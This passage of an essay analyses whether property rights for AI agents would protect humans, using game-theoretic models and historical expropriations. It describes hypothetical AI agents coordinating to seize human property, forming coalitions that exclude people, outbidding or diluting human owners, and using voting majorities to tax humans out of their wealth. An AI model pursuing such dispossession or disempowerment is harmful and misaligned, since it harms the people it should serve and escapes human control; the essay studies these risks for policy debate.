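Finally, AI agents could reserve property for AIs. Assadi replies that most possible ways of dividing the world never lead to war, and he sees no reason why coalitions should divide people from AIs. Mixed groups of people and AI agents might compete with each other instead. He thinks the division between people and AIs would become dangerous if people kept AI agents as slaves. Slave revolts have led to indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the deaths of the remaining French. Giving AI agents rights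 would make a revolt of all AIs against all people less natural.

He therefore relies on AI progress being gradual, coordination being imperfect, AI agents varying widely in ability, and those agents starting to own property early. He also assumes that they won't hate people in particular. In the AXRP interview, he puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from one AI, or one tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy.

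Someone must also want to build AI agents that can keep their wages. Assadi suggested that companies could train agents to hand over their earnings willingly, or that the law could give a company a partial stake in each agent it builds. Filan objected that a company able to train such generous agents would hardly need property rights to protect it from them. Assadi agreed, provided the training worked forever. He expects the first AI agents to be easy to align, but thinks their successors' values will gradually drift. Property rights would then become the main protection.

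### Agents that expect to become obsolete

Filan's main objection was that people who produce nothing are an obvious group to exclude from protection. An AI agent doing useful work could watch others seize human property and still conclude that useful owners were safe, because the economy would continue to depend on their effort. The economy would lose nothing if unproductive owners no longer had a reason to work.

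Assadi asked him to imagine three kinds of AI agent, all more capable than people, with A agents the weakest and C agents the strongest. The A agents have work today, but they will probably become obsolete and want to live on their savings, as people do now. If AI agents establish that the strong may rob owners who are no longer useful, the A agents will have helped make a rule that later ruins them. The B agents should expect the same after them, and so should the C agents if AI keeps improving.

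Economists would call this an overlapping-generations game, because each generation spends part of its life alongside the one before it and part alongside the one after. Suppose each generation of AI agents works for one period and is obsolete in the next. While it works, it could seize the property of the obsolete generation, so leaving that property alone costs it *c*. When it becomes obsolete itself, it keeps property worth *b* if the next generation leaves it alone. This second gain comes later and may never arrive, so the agents count each unit of it as only *k* units today, where *k* is less than 1. Any generation that robs elders who kept the rule loses its own protection. Each generation then does better by keeping the rule if

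*kb* > *c*.

If *c* is 10, *b* is 30 and *k* is 0.5, keeping the rule is worth 15 and costs 10, so the agents keep it. If they are less patient, or less confident in their successors, and *k* falls to 0.3, the rule is worth only 9 and they seize the property. Economic growth helps preserve the rule, because the savings each generation hopes to keep may be larger than the savings it could steal.

The rule also depends on there always being a next generation of agents. If agents knew which generation would be the last, the rule would unravel back to the present, just as peaceful trade does in a game with a known last round. Filan raised a version of this problem by suggesting that AI might eventually reach a physical limit. Assadi answered that agents could still become obsolete because of changes in fashion or in how companies work. He added that AI agents might want to retire, though he didn't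 want the argument to depend on that.

Upgrades cause a similar problem, because an agent that can always improve itself enough to stay useful does not need insurance against old age. Assadi asked why people could not be upgraded too. They might be, but Filan noted that the human brain was not designed with future upgrades in mind, as an AI can be.

If the best agents never expect to become obsolete, Assadi's argument depends on their need for weaker agents. In Filan's example, the best agents make up 60% of the workforce, weaker agents make up the other 40%, and no people work. If the best agents robbed people, the weaker ones might fear for their own savings and demand higher wages or stop work. Filan replied that the best agents could also get rid of the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought the weaker agents might wreck the computers first.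 He added that an economy may always need small, cheap models for simple jobs, so the victors would have to build new ones and persuade them to work. The weaker agents' usefulness therefore gives them some protection, but people would share it only if the weaker agents saw an attack on people as a threat to themselves.

### Whether the rule would cover people

Suppose the working generation in the same game could also take people's property, for a gain of *h*. If it protects all obsolete owners, including people, it gives up *c* + *h* and receives *kb*. If it protects only obsolete AI agents, it gives up *c* and still receives *kb*, because its members will become obsolete AI agents, not people. With *h* at 2 and the other figures as before, each generation gains 3 under the wider rule and 5 under the narrower one. Any *kb* large enough to support the wider rule also supports the narrower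 one, which leaves every generation of AI agents better off.

So the prospect of becoming obsolete gives AI agents a reason to want something like a pension system, but not a reason to include people in it. Assadi needs another argument for why the rule would cover people.

Expectations could provide one. The wider rule can last if agents believe that robbing people would cost them their own protection later. They do not have to be certain of it. Let *q* be the chance that the next generation would treat a seizure from people as a breach of the rule. An agent that robs people gains *h* and risks losing *kb*, so it holds back if

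*q* × *kb* > *h*.

In the example, *q* has to be above 2/15, or about 13%. If people owned twice as much, the threshold would be about 27%. So a modest doubt could protect people if their property was small compared with what AI agents hoped to keep in their own old age. This is the strongest case for Assadi's conclusion, and it depends on whether AI agents would have that doubt.

AI agents that seized human property might later lose their own, because a single seizure fits more than one rule. The agents could say they robbed people because the victims were human. Their successors could say the reason was that the victims were useless, and apply the same rule to obsolete AI agents. The successors would profit from this reading if they could persuade the next generation to accept it. Custom would also help protect people, because AI agents that grew rich under human law would inherit a property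 rule that covers people, and no single agent could replace it without knowing that the others would follow.

A custom can also break by accident. Filan imagined that each AI agent had a 0.5% chance of starting to seize people's property, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. With about 140 agents acting independently, there would be an even chance that at least one started. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AI agents might police one another to protect the system.

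The difference between people and AI agents is also unusually easy to see. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that robbing a clearly distinct group may look like a special case, so that nobody expects further robberies. If AI agents can agree that people are such a case, *q* falls towards zero. They would have good reason to agree, because the exception would make all of them richer, and they could write it into law before anyone acted on it.

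Filan gave the example of people killing pigs without worrying that they are setting a precedent for how more powerful beings will treat humans. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about more powerful beings coming later, whereas AI agents will know that better AI is on the way. He also said that pigs do not respect one another's lives, so there is no shared rule for people to break. These differences are real, but Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk, and who think about such successors all the time, still eat meat. They may not believe that anyone would class them with pigs.

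The boundary between people and AI agents would be harder to use if the two groups owned things together. If an agent could not cancel human shareholdings in a company without disturbing those of AI agents, an attempt to do so would alarm the AI shareholders. The same post recommends many kinds of robots and human-machine combinations, as well as friendship and trade between people and robots. It strongly advises against giving the two groups different laws from the start. Assadi similarly expects people to be safer if varied AI agents join mixed organisations gradually.

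This advice conflicts with the special duties that Salib and Goldstein would place on AI agents, such as the ban on buying weapons. Those duties would require a legal record of which owners are people and which are AI agents, and agents that later wanted to dispossess only people could use that record.

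## Whether one group can be dispossessed while other owners stay secure

Assadi's argument works only if an attack on human property frightens non-human owners. Assadi imagines AI agents remembering Martin Niemöller's poem about staying silent while the Nazis came for one group after another. Niemöller's own history suggests that this fear can come late. As Assadi tells it, the pastor at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident only when the regime turned on Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation.

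The Nazi state stripped Jewish families of their shops, homes and savings, but most German business owners kept their property. Buchheim and Scherner (2006) found in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* that industrial firms kept a good deal of control over what they produced and where they invested. Other owners could see who was being dispossessed and that they were not among the targets.

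### A ruler and two groups of citizens

Weingast, one of the three economists behind the theory of the natural state, had earlier studied when citizens defend one another's rights. The game in Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, has a ruler and two groups, A and B. The ruler can rob either group or both, and an attack fails only if both groups resist it. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, ran a version of the game in a laboratory. If nobody resists, the payoffs are:

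| The ruler's choice | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both groups alone | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Rob A and give B a share | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Rob both groups | 12 | 2 | 2 |

Resisting costs a group 1, whether or not it works. If both groups resist, the ruler gets nothing and each group gets 7.

Suppose the ruler robs A and gives B a share. A would resist if B did too, because A would then get 7 instead of 2. But B gets 9 by standing by and only 7 by helping, so B stands by. A cannot win alone and accepts the loss. The robbery reduces the total wealth of the three from 22 to 19, but the ruler and B, who could stop it, both gain from it.

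Weingast showed that repeating the game can protect both groups. Suppose B expects the ruler to rob both groups in every later round if B doesn't help A now. B would then lose 6 in each later round by standing by, but only 2 today by helping. With these payoffs, B helps if it values next round's income at more than a quarter of this round's, and a ruler who foresees this leaves both groups alone.

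This is a simple version of Assadi's argument. But the repeated game has another stable outcome, in which everyone expects the ruler to keep robbing A and never rob B. B then collects 9 a round, more than the 8 it would get if nobody were robbed. Patience doesn't help A here, because the more B cares about the future, the more it values this arrangement.

B's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks it is to be robbed next. Suppose each round has a seven-in-eight chance of leading to another, so that B can expect seven more rounds. If helping A ends the robbery for good, B gets 7 now and 8 a round afterwards, or 63 in total. Standing by is worth 72 if the ruler never turns on B, and 23 if he robs both groups from the next round on. B does better by helping if it thinks the chance that he will rob both is more than about 18%.

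That calculation leaves out the punishment B might face for helping. Cason and Mui point out that the ruler can make B the new victim and offer A the share. If A accepts, B ends up with 21. B may therefore stay quiet for fear that resisting will make it the next victim.

England's Glorious Revolution, one of Weingast's cases, fits the hopeful version, but only after a delay. In the early 1680s Charles II drove the Whigs out of local government with the help of their rivals, the Tories. The Tories profited from this until his successor, James II, turned on them too. In 1688 the two parties combined against James, and afterwards they set out in the Declaration of Rights which royal acts they would not accept. Such a list helps because each party can tell when the other expects it to resist.

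Students at two universities played the game for money in a laboratory, where it was described in neutral language that didn't mention rulers or robbery. One version had the seven-in-eight chance of continuing, which makes future rounds matter far more than Weingast's peaceful outcome requires. After the first 20 rounds, leaders in that version attacked in 88% of rounds, compared with 93% when players met new partners every time. Nearly all the later attacks targeted only one victim.

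Leaders also learned to retaliate. In a version with eight-round games, the favoured player was the only one to resist the first attack in nine games, and in eight of them the leader made that player the next victim. When Cason and Mui shuffled the players' labels every round so that the leader could not tell who had resisted, favoured players became significantly more likely to help.

Private messages between the two groups also helped, cutting attacks in the seven-in-eight version to 53%. But resistance succeeded less than 4% of the time when only the victim announced that it would resist, compared with between 48% and 70% when both groups did. A later experiment, *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015), replaced each player with a group and found the same rates of attack and resistance.

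Students playing for perhaps $30 are a poor guide to how AI agents would behave. AI agents might coordinate much better, though that would help those planning a seizure as well as those opposing it. The more useful result, about incentives, suggests that if AI owners stood to receive part of what people lost, human protests would probably do little unless some of those owners first committed to resisting.

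### Coalitions without a ruler

In Weingast's model, the ruler chooses the victim. AI agents with no ruler above them would have to settle among themselves who belongs. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) presents a model of this problem. In this model, each member of a society has some amount of power, and nobody can make a binding promise. Under majority rule, a group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else and take all the resources. In a simple version, its members then divide the resources in proportion to their power.

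The winners then face the same problem, because some of them may be able to eliminate the rest. Before joining a takeover, each member has to consider whether it would survive the next one. A group is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller self-enforcing group with more than half of its power. A single member is self-enforcing because it has nobody left to eliminate, and larger groups can be checked from there in order of size. If more than one self-enforcing group could win, the one with the least total power rules, because its members get larger shares.

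In a group where members A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two can beat the third. But if A and B eliminated C, B would then eliminate A, so A refuses to take part. The weaker member of any other pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three stay in the group.

We can add a fourth member, with a power of 0.5, to represent the human population acting as one body. The three original members could then represent blocs of AI agents. Acemoglu and colleagues model human politics and do not extend the model to AI.

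The total is now 12.5, so a group needs more than 6.25 to win. The three blocs have 12 and are already safe from one another, so they can drop the people without endangering themselves. If the people joined 3 and 4 against 5, the group would have a power of 7.5, but 4 is more than half of that and would then eliminate the other two. The same would happen with any other pair, because the stronger bloc would outweigh the weaker one and the people together.

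If the people have a power of 1.1 instead, the total is 13.1 and a group needs more than 6.55 to win. The people and members 3 and 4 together have 8.1. Member 4 has slightly less than half of that, so it cannot take over alone, and no pair inside the group would last. The other two groups that could win and last have powers of 10.1 and 12, so this group, which has the least power of the three, rules and excludes 5, the strongest member. The share of 3 rises from 25% to 37% and that of 4 from 33% to 49%, while the people get 14%.

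Once agent 5 has gone, agent 3 needs the people, because agent 4 would eliminate it without them. Agent 3's fear of being next therefore protects the people, even if they produce nothing and nobody likes them. This protection would end abruptly if the people's power slipped from 1.1 to 0.9, because agent 4 would then outweigh them and agent 3 combined and eliminate both. So agent 4 would have a reason to weaken the people gradually, and agent 3 would have a reason to stop it.

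A group may also be dispossessed even if it is powerful enough to matter. Suppose two separate human groups have powers of 1.1 and 1.2. The blocs with powers of 3 and 4 need only one of them, and they choose the weaker because it claims a smaller share. The 1.2 group loses everything, although it could have filled the same place.

AI agents would also be at risk in this model. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when members have nearly equal power, only groups of certain sizes, such as 1, 3, 7 or 15, last under majority rule. Among ten near-equals, seven would rule and three would lose everything. Agents facing that risk might well prefer a property rule that protected all ten, which supports Assadi's premise that AI agents need secure property. But they would not need to extend it to an eleventh member too weak to affect the result.

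The model leaves out production, so eliminating a member doesn't make the others work or invest less out of fear. It also assumes that everyone knows exactly how much power the others have. If 3 was unsure of its position, it might keep people in the group as insurance even when their power appeared to be less than 1. 3 would probably give up little by doing this, but it would help only if people had some power to contribute.

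### Selective protection in Mexico

A coalition that wants to enforce rules against outsiders must avoid creating an enforcer strong enough to rob its own members. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk 2019) offers a possible solution. A ruler's threats are believable only if he has the resources to carry them out, and he needs more when many people defy him at once. Elites can therefore make the same ruler strong for some purposes and weak for others by jointly obeying threats that serve them and jointly defying those that don't. Ertürk mainly considers threats that discipline elite members who break ranks, but threats against outsiders' property could work the same way.

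This argument is theoretical, but Mexico offers evidence that a similar arrangement can last. Haber, Razo and Maurer (2003), in *The Politics of Property Rights*, studied the country from 1876 to 1929. Porfirio Díaz took power after decades of coups and civil wars, with little money and no credible way to promise that he would respect everyone's property. He instead made promises only to selected bankers and manufacturers, who received restricted charters, tariffs and tax privileges that raised their profits. They shared part of these profits with ministers, generals and state governors, some of whom sat on company boards.

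Díaz needed the support of these powerful men, who would also have lost income if he had robbed a protected company. Investors could therefore trust him even without courts that protected everybody. Haber and colleagues conclude that investors care whether the government will protect their own property, and need not care whether it protects other people's. This selective protection supported rapid growth under Díaz, even as many villages lost land to large estates.

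The revolution that began in 1910 put the arrangement under much more strain. Between 1911 and 1929 Mexico had several civil wars and rebellions, and assassins killed three men who had served as president. Haber and colleagues found that most large factories survived and that manufacturers were soon investing again. Oil production kept rising through the fighting, even after the 1917 constitution declared underground oil the property of the nation. It reached about 193 million barrels in 1921, when only the United States produced more. Haber and colleagues attribute most of the later decline to geology, as salt water flooded the old wells.

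The banks did much worse. Governments short of money forced them to lend, and in 1916 Venustiano Carranza's government seized their reserves. This made credit scarce, but investment in factories and oil wells continued. If expropriation alarmed owners in general, taking money from the country's largest financial companies should have stopped that investment. In the 1920s the government needed banks again and let bankers help write the law that would govern them.

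Selective protection may still have harmed Mexico's economy, since nobody knows how much investors would have built if everyone's rights had been secure. Some investors may also have stayed because they could not move their oil wells, and foreign companies had governments that might intervene. But Assadi's argument holds only if a seizure causes a loss larger than what the powerful gain from it, and Mexico's protected industries seem to have suffered little of that loss.

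Some villagers outside the arrangement eventually fought back. In Morelos, where sugar estates had taken land and water, they followed Emiliano Zapata into the revolution. They had arms and numbers to fight with. The security of other owners' property had done little to help them during the previous thirty years.

### Monasteries and landlords

Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII's government took the property of an entire class of owners. It closed about 800 religious houses, which by common estimates held roughly a quarter of England's land. Monasteries were among the oldest owners in the country, and they held their estates under the same courts as everyone else. Parliament passed the laws for the seizure, and nobles and gentry who sat in it later bought much of the land.

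The dissolution of the English monasteries does not seem to have ruined confidence in property. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, used a survey of church income from 1535 to compare parishes. Parishes where monasteries had earned more later had more gentry, more enclosed land, more patents for farming inventions, more textile mills and a larger share of people working outside farming. They favour the explanation that the sales of monastic land moved it out of old forms of tenure and into the hands of commercial farmers.

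The comparison is between parishes, so it cannot rule out that the seizure did some harm everywhere. But the parishes with the most confiscated land later did better than the others, which makes a general collapse like that of War Communism very hard to believe.

Some owners were right to fear that they would be next. In 1547 Edward VI's government dissolved more than 2,000 chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead. The seizures had spread from monasteries to other religious property, but they largely stopped there. When the Catholic Mary I restored the pope's authority in 1554, the settlement let the buyers of former monastic land keep it. By then they were too numerous and powerful for even a queen sympathetic to the Church to dispossess.

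As compensation, an ordinary monk who cooperated typically got a pension of about £5 a year, roughly what a labourer earned, and many found work as parish priests. Tens of thousands of people joined the Pilgrimage of Grace, a northern revolt in 1536, partly to defend the monasteries. The government executed its leaders, and in 1539 it executed three abbots who had resisted.

Taiwan took land from its landlords far more gently. Chen Cheng, who directed the reform, gives an official account in *Land Reform in Taiwan* (1961). Farm rents had often taken half the harvest or more, until the government capped them at 37.5% of the main crop in 1949. In 1953 it let landlords keep about three hectares of medium-quality rice land and made them sell the rest. It bought about 139,000 hectares from some 106,000 landlord households and resold it to about 195,000 farming households.

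The price was two and a half times the annual main crop. Landlords received 70% of it in bonds, payable over ten years in rice or sweet potatoes at 4% interest, and 30% in shares of four state companies. Payment in crops protected them from inflation. Japanese landlords had no such protection when their government forced them to sell a few years earlier. The sociologist Ronald Dore describes in *Land Reform in Japan* (1959) how the state fixed prices before severe inflation wiped out most of the payments' value.

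Neither country's economy collapsed, and both went on to grow exceptionally fast. The reforms had clear limits. A factory owner in Taipei could tell that the law covered rented farmland above a certain size, and that the government wanted more factories. Taiwan's rulers had recently arrived from the mainland and owned little of the island's farmland. In 1947 their troops had killed thousands of people, including many of the local elite, while putting down an uprising, so the landlords were in no position to resist.

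These seizures were partial. Monks and landlords could still earn a living, and the landlords kept their homes, some land and the same legal status as their neighbours. Humans who lost their property and could not sell their work would be far worse off. But for AI agents worried about precedent, a limited seizure with some compensation would be safer than a total one without any. A law that forced humans to sell their land at a quarter of its value might alarm other owners much less than armed robbery would, even if the humans could not live on the proceeds.

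### Three colonial cases

Assadi accepts that powerful societies have often taken weaker ones' property, but thinks the usual examples exaggerate how much they took. He also argues that the worst cases mostly involved groups that met in war and had no common legal system. He discusses British India, the Cherokee and Tasmania most closely.

He is right that the British did not confiscate all property in India and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Princes still governed about two-fifths of the territory when British rule ended. But the reasons they survived are less reassuring for people with nothing to offer. *Land, Landlords, and the British Raj* (Metcalf 1979) follows the great landlords of Awadh, a kingdom the British annexed in 1856. Officials at first gave many of the landlords' villages to other claimants, and many of these landlords joined the rebellion of 1857.

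The following year the governor-general declared almost all land in the province confiscated. He then returned estates to landlords who submitted, and soon gave many of them the power to judge cases. The British had concluded that men with armed followers and local influence were safer as allies. In the terms of the natural state, they gave the landlords a rent to keep the peace. Their tenants had less to bargain with, and many had very little security.

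The Cherokee are a harder test for Assadi's argument because they had done much of what he recommends. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution, a newspaper, commercial farms and treaties with the United States. Some owned plantations worked by enslaved people. Georgia extended its laws over their territory and barred them from testifying in court against white people. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia gave the land to white citizens by lottery. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 died.

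Assadi blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. He considers the policy a mistake even from the American point of view, because it made other tribes distrust negotiation and led to more wars. He contrasts it with Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy of encouraging modern farming so that Indians would need less land.

Historians generally see less of a break between the two. *Jefferson and the Indians* (Wallace 1999) describes Jefferson's constant pursuit of Indian land. In a private 1803 letter, Jefferson hoped that influential Indians would fall into debt at government trading posts, so that they would sell land to pay. He also considered moving tribes west of the Mississippi.

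In *Unworthy Republic*, Saunt (2020) finds that the expulsions of the 1830s were in good part calculated. Planters wanted the land for cotton, and investors in New York and Boston backed companies that bought up Indian land in the South. As property owners, these people should have been especially worried if taking one group's property threatened everyone's. They seem instead to have regarded the land as a good investment, protected by the same courts that had failed the Cherokee.

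Assadi is right that expulsion was expensive. The war against the Seminoles in Florida from 1835 to 1842 alone cost the United States at least $30 million. But it was expensive because the victims fought back, not because white owners stopped trusting the law.

Assadi's most plausible example of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out is Tasmania. He says that the Tasmanians resembled a human group from half a million years ago and had no authorities with whom Europeans could negotiate. The comparison is wrong, because the Tasmanians were modern humans whose ancestors had walked from the Australian mainland, and they managed large hunting grounds by burning them. The claim that they had no authorities to negotiate with conflicts with what happened at the end of the war.

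British settlers began arriving in Tasmania in 1803, when several thousand Aboriginal people lived there. Fighting spread with the sheep farms in the 1820s. *The Black War* (Clements, 2014) describes years of ambushes and raids that killed more than 200 colonists and far more Aboriginal people. In 1830 the governor sent a line of more than 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the island to drive out the remaining bands, but they caught almost nobody.

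The colony then sent George Augustus Robinson to persuade the survivors to give up. Reynolds (1995) argues in *Fate of a Free People* that they stopped fighting as part of a negotiated agreement and believed they could return. Instead, about 200 people went into exile on Flinders Island, where disease killed most of them. Only 47 were left when the government moved them back in 1847. Today's Aboriginal Tasmanian community descends largely from women who had lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

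Negotiation was possible, but the British broke their side of the agreement once the Tasmanians could no longer hurt them. Settlers' land grants remained valid throughout, and the wool trade grew. Nothing in the episode suggests that dispossessing the Tasmanians made the settlers feel less secure.

Assadi thinks these cases support his hope for gradual integration under one legal system, since the danger is greatest when a powerful and separate society arrives suddenly. Tasmania and Taiwan partly support this. Taiwan's landlords belonged to the society that took their land, and they received bonds and kept their rights as citizens. The Tasmanians were in practice outside the colony's legal community, and most of them died. But English monks and German Jews were dispossessed even though they had lived under the same law as their neighbours for generations. Assadi attributes the Holocaust to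 an irrational ideology, which he doesn't expect from AI. The robbery that preceded it required much less irrationality, since many ordinary buyers acquired businesses and homes cheaply.

Sharing a legal system protects weaker owners only in some cases. Georgia brought the Cherokee under its law and used that law to silence them in court. A common system protects a weaker owner when he can use the same courts on the same terms as other owners, and when those in power would find it awkward to change the terms for him alone. The second condition matters because an act of Parliament can end equal access to the courts even after it has lasted for centuries.

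### When the fear would protect people

In Assadi's example, the other 49 states could combine against Alaskans, but a similar coalition could equally form against Texans or any small state with valuable land. Americans also divide by party, religion, occupation and age, and the majority on one question is often split on the next, so nobody can be confident of always being in the group that takes. An owner in Ohio who let the others rob Alaska would have good reason to think the chance of being next was well above 18%.

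People would get similar protection if the division between people and AIs were only one of many, with AI agents also divided among themselves. They would get much less if AI agents treated humanity as a special case, as white Americans treated Indians and English landowners treated monks.

Whether other owners oppose a seizure also depends on what happens to the proceeds. When Carranza's government seized bank reserves, it spent the money on its own survival. The English Crown sold monastic land to the people who might otherwise have objected, and they became its firmest defenders. AI agents planning to take human property would benefit from spreading it widely among other AI owners. To object, those owners would have to fear being next more than they valued a certain and immediate gain, and each would know that the others had received the same offer.

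People could make that offer less attractive by keeping some power. In the coalition model, a population with a power of 1.1 survives because one of the stronger members would be in danger without it. The Awadh landlords had followers who could fight, and the British paid to keep them quiet. Neither case depends on owners seeing an attack on one as an attack on all. Scottish landlords cleared tenants off their Highland estates while other property in Britain stayed secure. Those tenants had neither legal title nor a powerful ally who needed them.

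Seizures that happened are easier to notice than those that fear prevented, so owners may have left many weak groups alone for the reason Assadi gives without historians recording it. But his argument has to hold even when AI agents could easily rob people and everyone could see who the victims would be. In the historical cases most like this, other owners usually kept their property and often bought some of what the victims had lost.

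## Losing wealth under laws that AI agents help to make

Henry VIII and the state of Georgia took land from its owners. People could also lose most of their property's value while every court still recognised them as the owners. AI agents could cause this loss without breaking the property rule that Assadi wants them to keep, so other AI agents that own property would have little reason to be alarmed.

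### A fortune that doesn't keep up

Suppose a retired teacher has $1 million in bonds that pay her $50,000 a year. She spends $5,000 a year on the land and energy behind her food, housing and heating. AI agents then make the economy grow by 30% a year, and because they also want land and energy, the prices of both rise just as fast. After five years, the teacher pays about $18,600 a year for the same land and energy. After nine, she would need $53,000, which is more than her income. She still has her $1 million in bonds, her taxes haven't gone up, and manufactured goods may cost her almost nothing.

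If her savings had grown with the economy, they would have been worth $10.6 million after nine years, and land and energy would still have taken a tenth of her income. How ordinary owners fare therefore depends heavily on whether they could own a share of everything that grows.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives several reasons to doubt that people could live as rentiers in an AI economy. Index funds mostly hold large, established companies, while the growth in an economic revolution tends to come from new ones. Outsiders often cannot buy into those early, and the most successful may need little outside money. AI agents would also keep part of what they produced, which they could save and invest. To capture all of it, human owners would have to charge each agent the most it was willing to pay, which they could not know in a fast-changing economy.

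If people start with the whole economy and lose 1% of their remaining share to AI agents in each round of investment, they will have about half of it left after 69 rounds. The essay suggests that established owners today probably capture less than half of new value. If people kept exactly half of their share in each round, they would own about a thousandth of the economy after ten rounds.

People's share of wealth can shrink without their becoming poorer, though. If the economy doubled in each of those ten rounds, people would finish as rich as they began. The essay accepts that nearly everyone might live far better than today while humanity's share approached zero. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly finds the case for economic disempowerment unconvincing as stated, because at least a small fraction of people would still draw large incomes from capital after wages had gone. The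 share matters mainly when people must outbid AI agents for something scarce, like the teacher's land, or when wealth buys political influence.

### Bad bargains and diluted shares

People could also sell their property too cheaply. Suppose a farmer's field is worth $100,000 as farmland. An AI agent knows it would be worth $2 million as the site of a new kind of factory, and offers $150,000. The farmer accepts and gets $50,000 of a $1.9 million gain. No court would object, because the agent neither lied nor used force. Competing agents might bid the price up, but only if they also knew the field's value as a factory site.

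Shareholders depend on managers in much the same way. Suppose a woman owns 1% of a company with 100 million shares, and its AI managers issue 900 million more. She now owns 0.1%. This doesn't harm her if the buyers pay a fair price, because the company gains what they pay. But if the managers issue the shares to themselves for almost nothing, she loses nearly 90% of her investment. Company law has rules against that, but shareholders have to notice the problem and prove it. According to the essay, both are likely to get harder when managers think faster than their investors and work in industries the investors don't understand.

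One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* replied that these problems would mostly disappear if people had AI agents reliably on their side. The farmer's agent would tell him what the field was worth, and the shareholder's would read the accounts. This seems right, but it makes the safety of people's property depend on aligning AI, a dependence Hanson and Assadi hoped to avoid.

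The essay's main historical evidence is the landed aristocracy. When industrialisation began, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, and factories and railways needed huge investments. But within one or two centuries, aristocrats had lost their dominance, often peacefully. Readers disagreed about whether this is bad news. One pointed out that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Another answered that these heirs are a small remnant of a class that once numbered 3 or 4 million people, about 2% of Europe's population.

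The richer heirs are mildly encouraging for anyone worried about poverty rather than rank. But an aristocrat whose rents were falling could go into business, take a job or marry an industrialist's daughter, while people who had fallen behind AI agents might have no similar options.

### Taxes that apply to everyone

People could lose more wealth to new laws than to bad investments. Economists have long liked taxes on land, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. Suppose a plot could earn $10,000 a year in rent and sells for $200,000 because buyers want a 5% return. A tax of $9,000 a year leaves the owner $1,000, and the price falls to $20,000. A family that lives on the plot and collects no rent must now pay the $9,000 a year from other income or savings, or sell for a tenth of the old price.

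The same tax would apply to AI agents, but those with factories on their land could easily afford it, and they might vote to spend the revenue on computing power. Legislators could also tax idle wealth and exempt wealth that its owner actively manages, and this law, like the first, would not need to mention people.

Humans would have some protection here, for the reason Assadi gives. An obsolete AI agent living on its savings would pay the tax on idle wealth too, so agents that expected to become obsolete would have a reason to vote against it. They would have less reason to oppose a tax on farmland or houses, which an obsolete agent doesn't need.

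Native Americans lost a great deal of land through lawful steps like these. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the US government divided reservations into family plots and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. It held the plots in trust at first, so owners could not sell them and owed no tax on them. A 1906 law let officials end the trust early. Many owners then sold cheaply or lost their plots over unpaid taxes. Native American land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. Most of the lost land was what remained after the division, but individual owners lost more than 20 million acres, often after the government had given them full legal title.

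### If AI agents could vote

A person takes 18 years to reach voting age, while an AI agent can be copied in moments. If a country gave the vote to a million agents and their number doubled every year, within eight years they would outnumber the roughly 155 million Americans who voted in the 2024 presidential election. Epoch AI's upper estimate for 2027 is 171 million agents running at once, which is more than that turnout.

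An AI majority could elect AI agents to every office and amend the constitution to allow a 100% tax on human wealth. It could also raise land taxes until people could no longer afford to live anywhere. All of this would be legal, so even agents that always obeyed the law could do it.

AI agents might not vote together. Agents that owned land would want different taxes from agents that rented it, and some might side with people. Any majority that taxed one group out of existence would set a precedent that later majorities could use against other groups. But Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects many agents to share a handful of underlying models, which would make their decisions highly correlated. A million copies of one model may therefore vote almost as a bloc.

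A country could limit this by giving AI agents a fixed share of seats, or one vote per model instead of one per copy. Such rules would have to survive pressure from the agents they restrained, and it would be simpler to give AI agents no vote.

### Property rights without votes

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI agents private-law rights, which companies and most foreign residents already have without a vote in national elections. They also suggest banning AI agents from buying political influence. People would then write the laws for an economy that AI agents mostly ran, and could tax it to support themselves.

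In his essay "Give AIs a stake in the future", the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people will be completely outcompeted by AI, so their shares and any basic income will be worth something only if laws, contracts and property rights survive. He therefore wants AI agents to find it worthwhile to stay within those laws. Americans with six-figure salaries, he notes, pay roughly a fifth of their income to old people. They do so because breaking the law or emigrating would be worse, not because they love retirees. They might leave if the rate were 99%, and AI agents might do the same.

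Patel thinks people are in a strong position to make this bargain. They own the chips, the factories and the power contracts, and an AI firm that leased these would grow faster than one that tried to build its own civilisation in the desert. He also thinks existing institutions can adapt a great deal. American lawmakers in 1780 could not have imagined Apple, yet the US government still governs it.

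But American retirees vote at higher rates than younger adults, and the workers who support them expect to retire one day. Humans might lack these advantages in a society shared with AI agents. Patel's comparison applies to humans only as long as they keep control of the tax system.

Jan Kulveit, who led the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, mainly objects that a state will keep redistributing AI wealth only if people keep a great deal of influence over the state. He finds few or no cases of a group that kept its political power after losing all its economic power. He adds that the government can control Apple partly because human workers still earn much of the national income and the government needs their support. He also doubts that people could invest in the whole economy, citing *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. He thinks a culture produced largely by AI might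 persuade people to hand over control.

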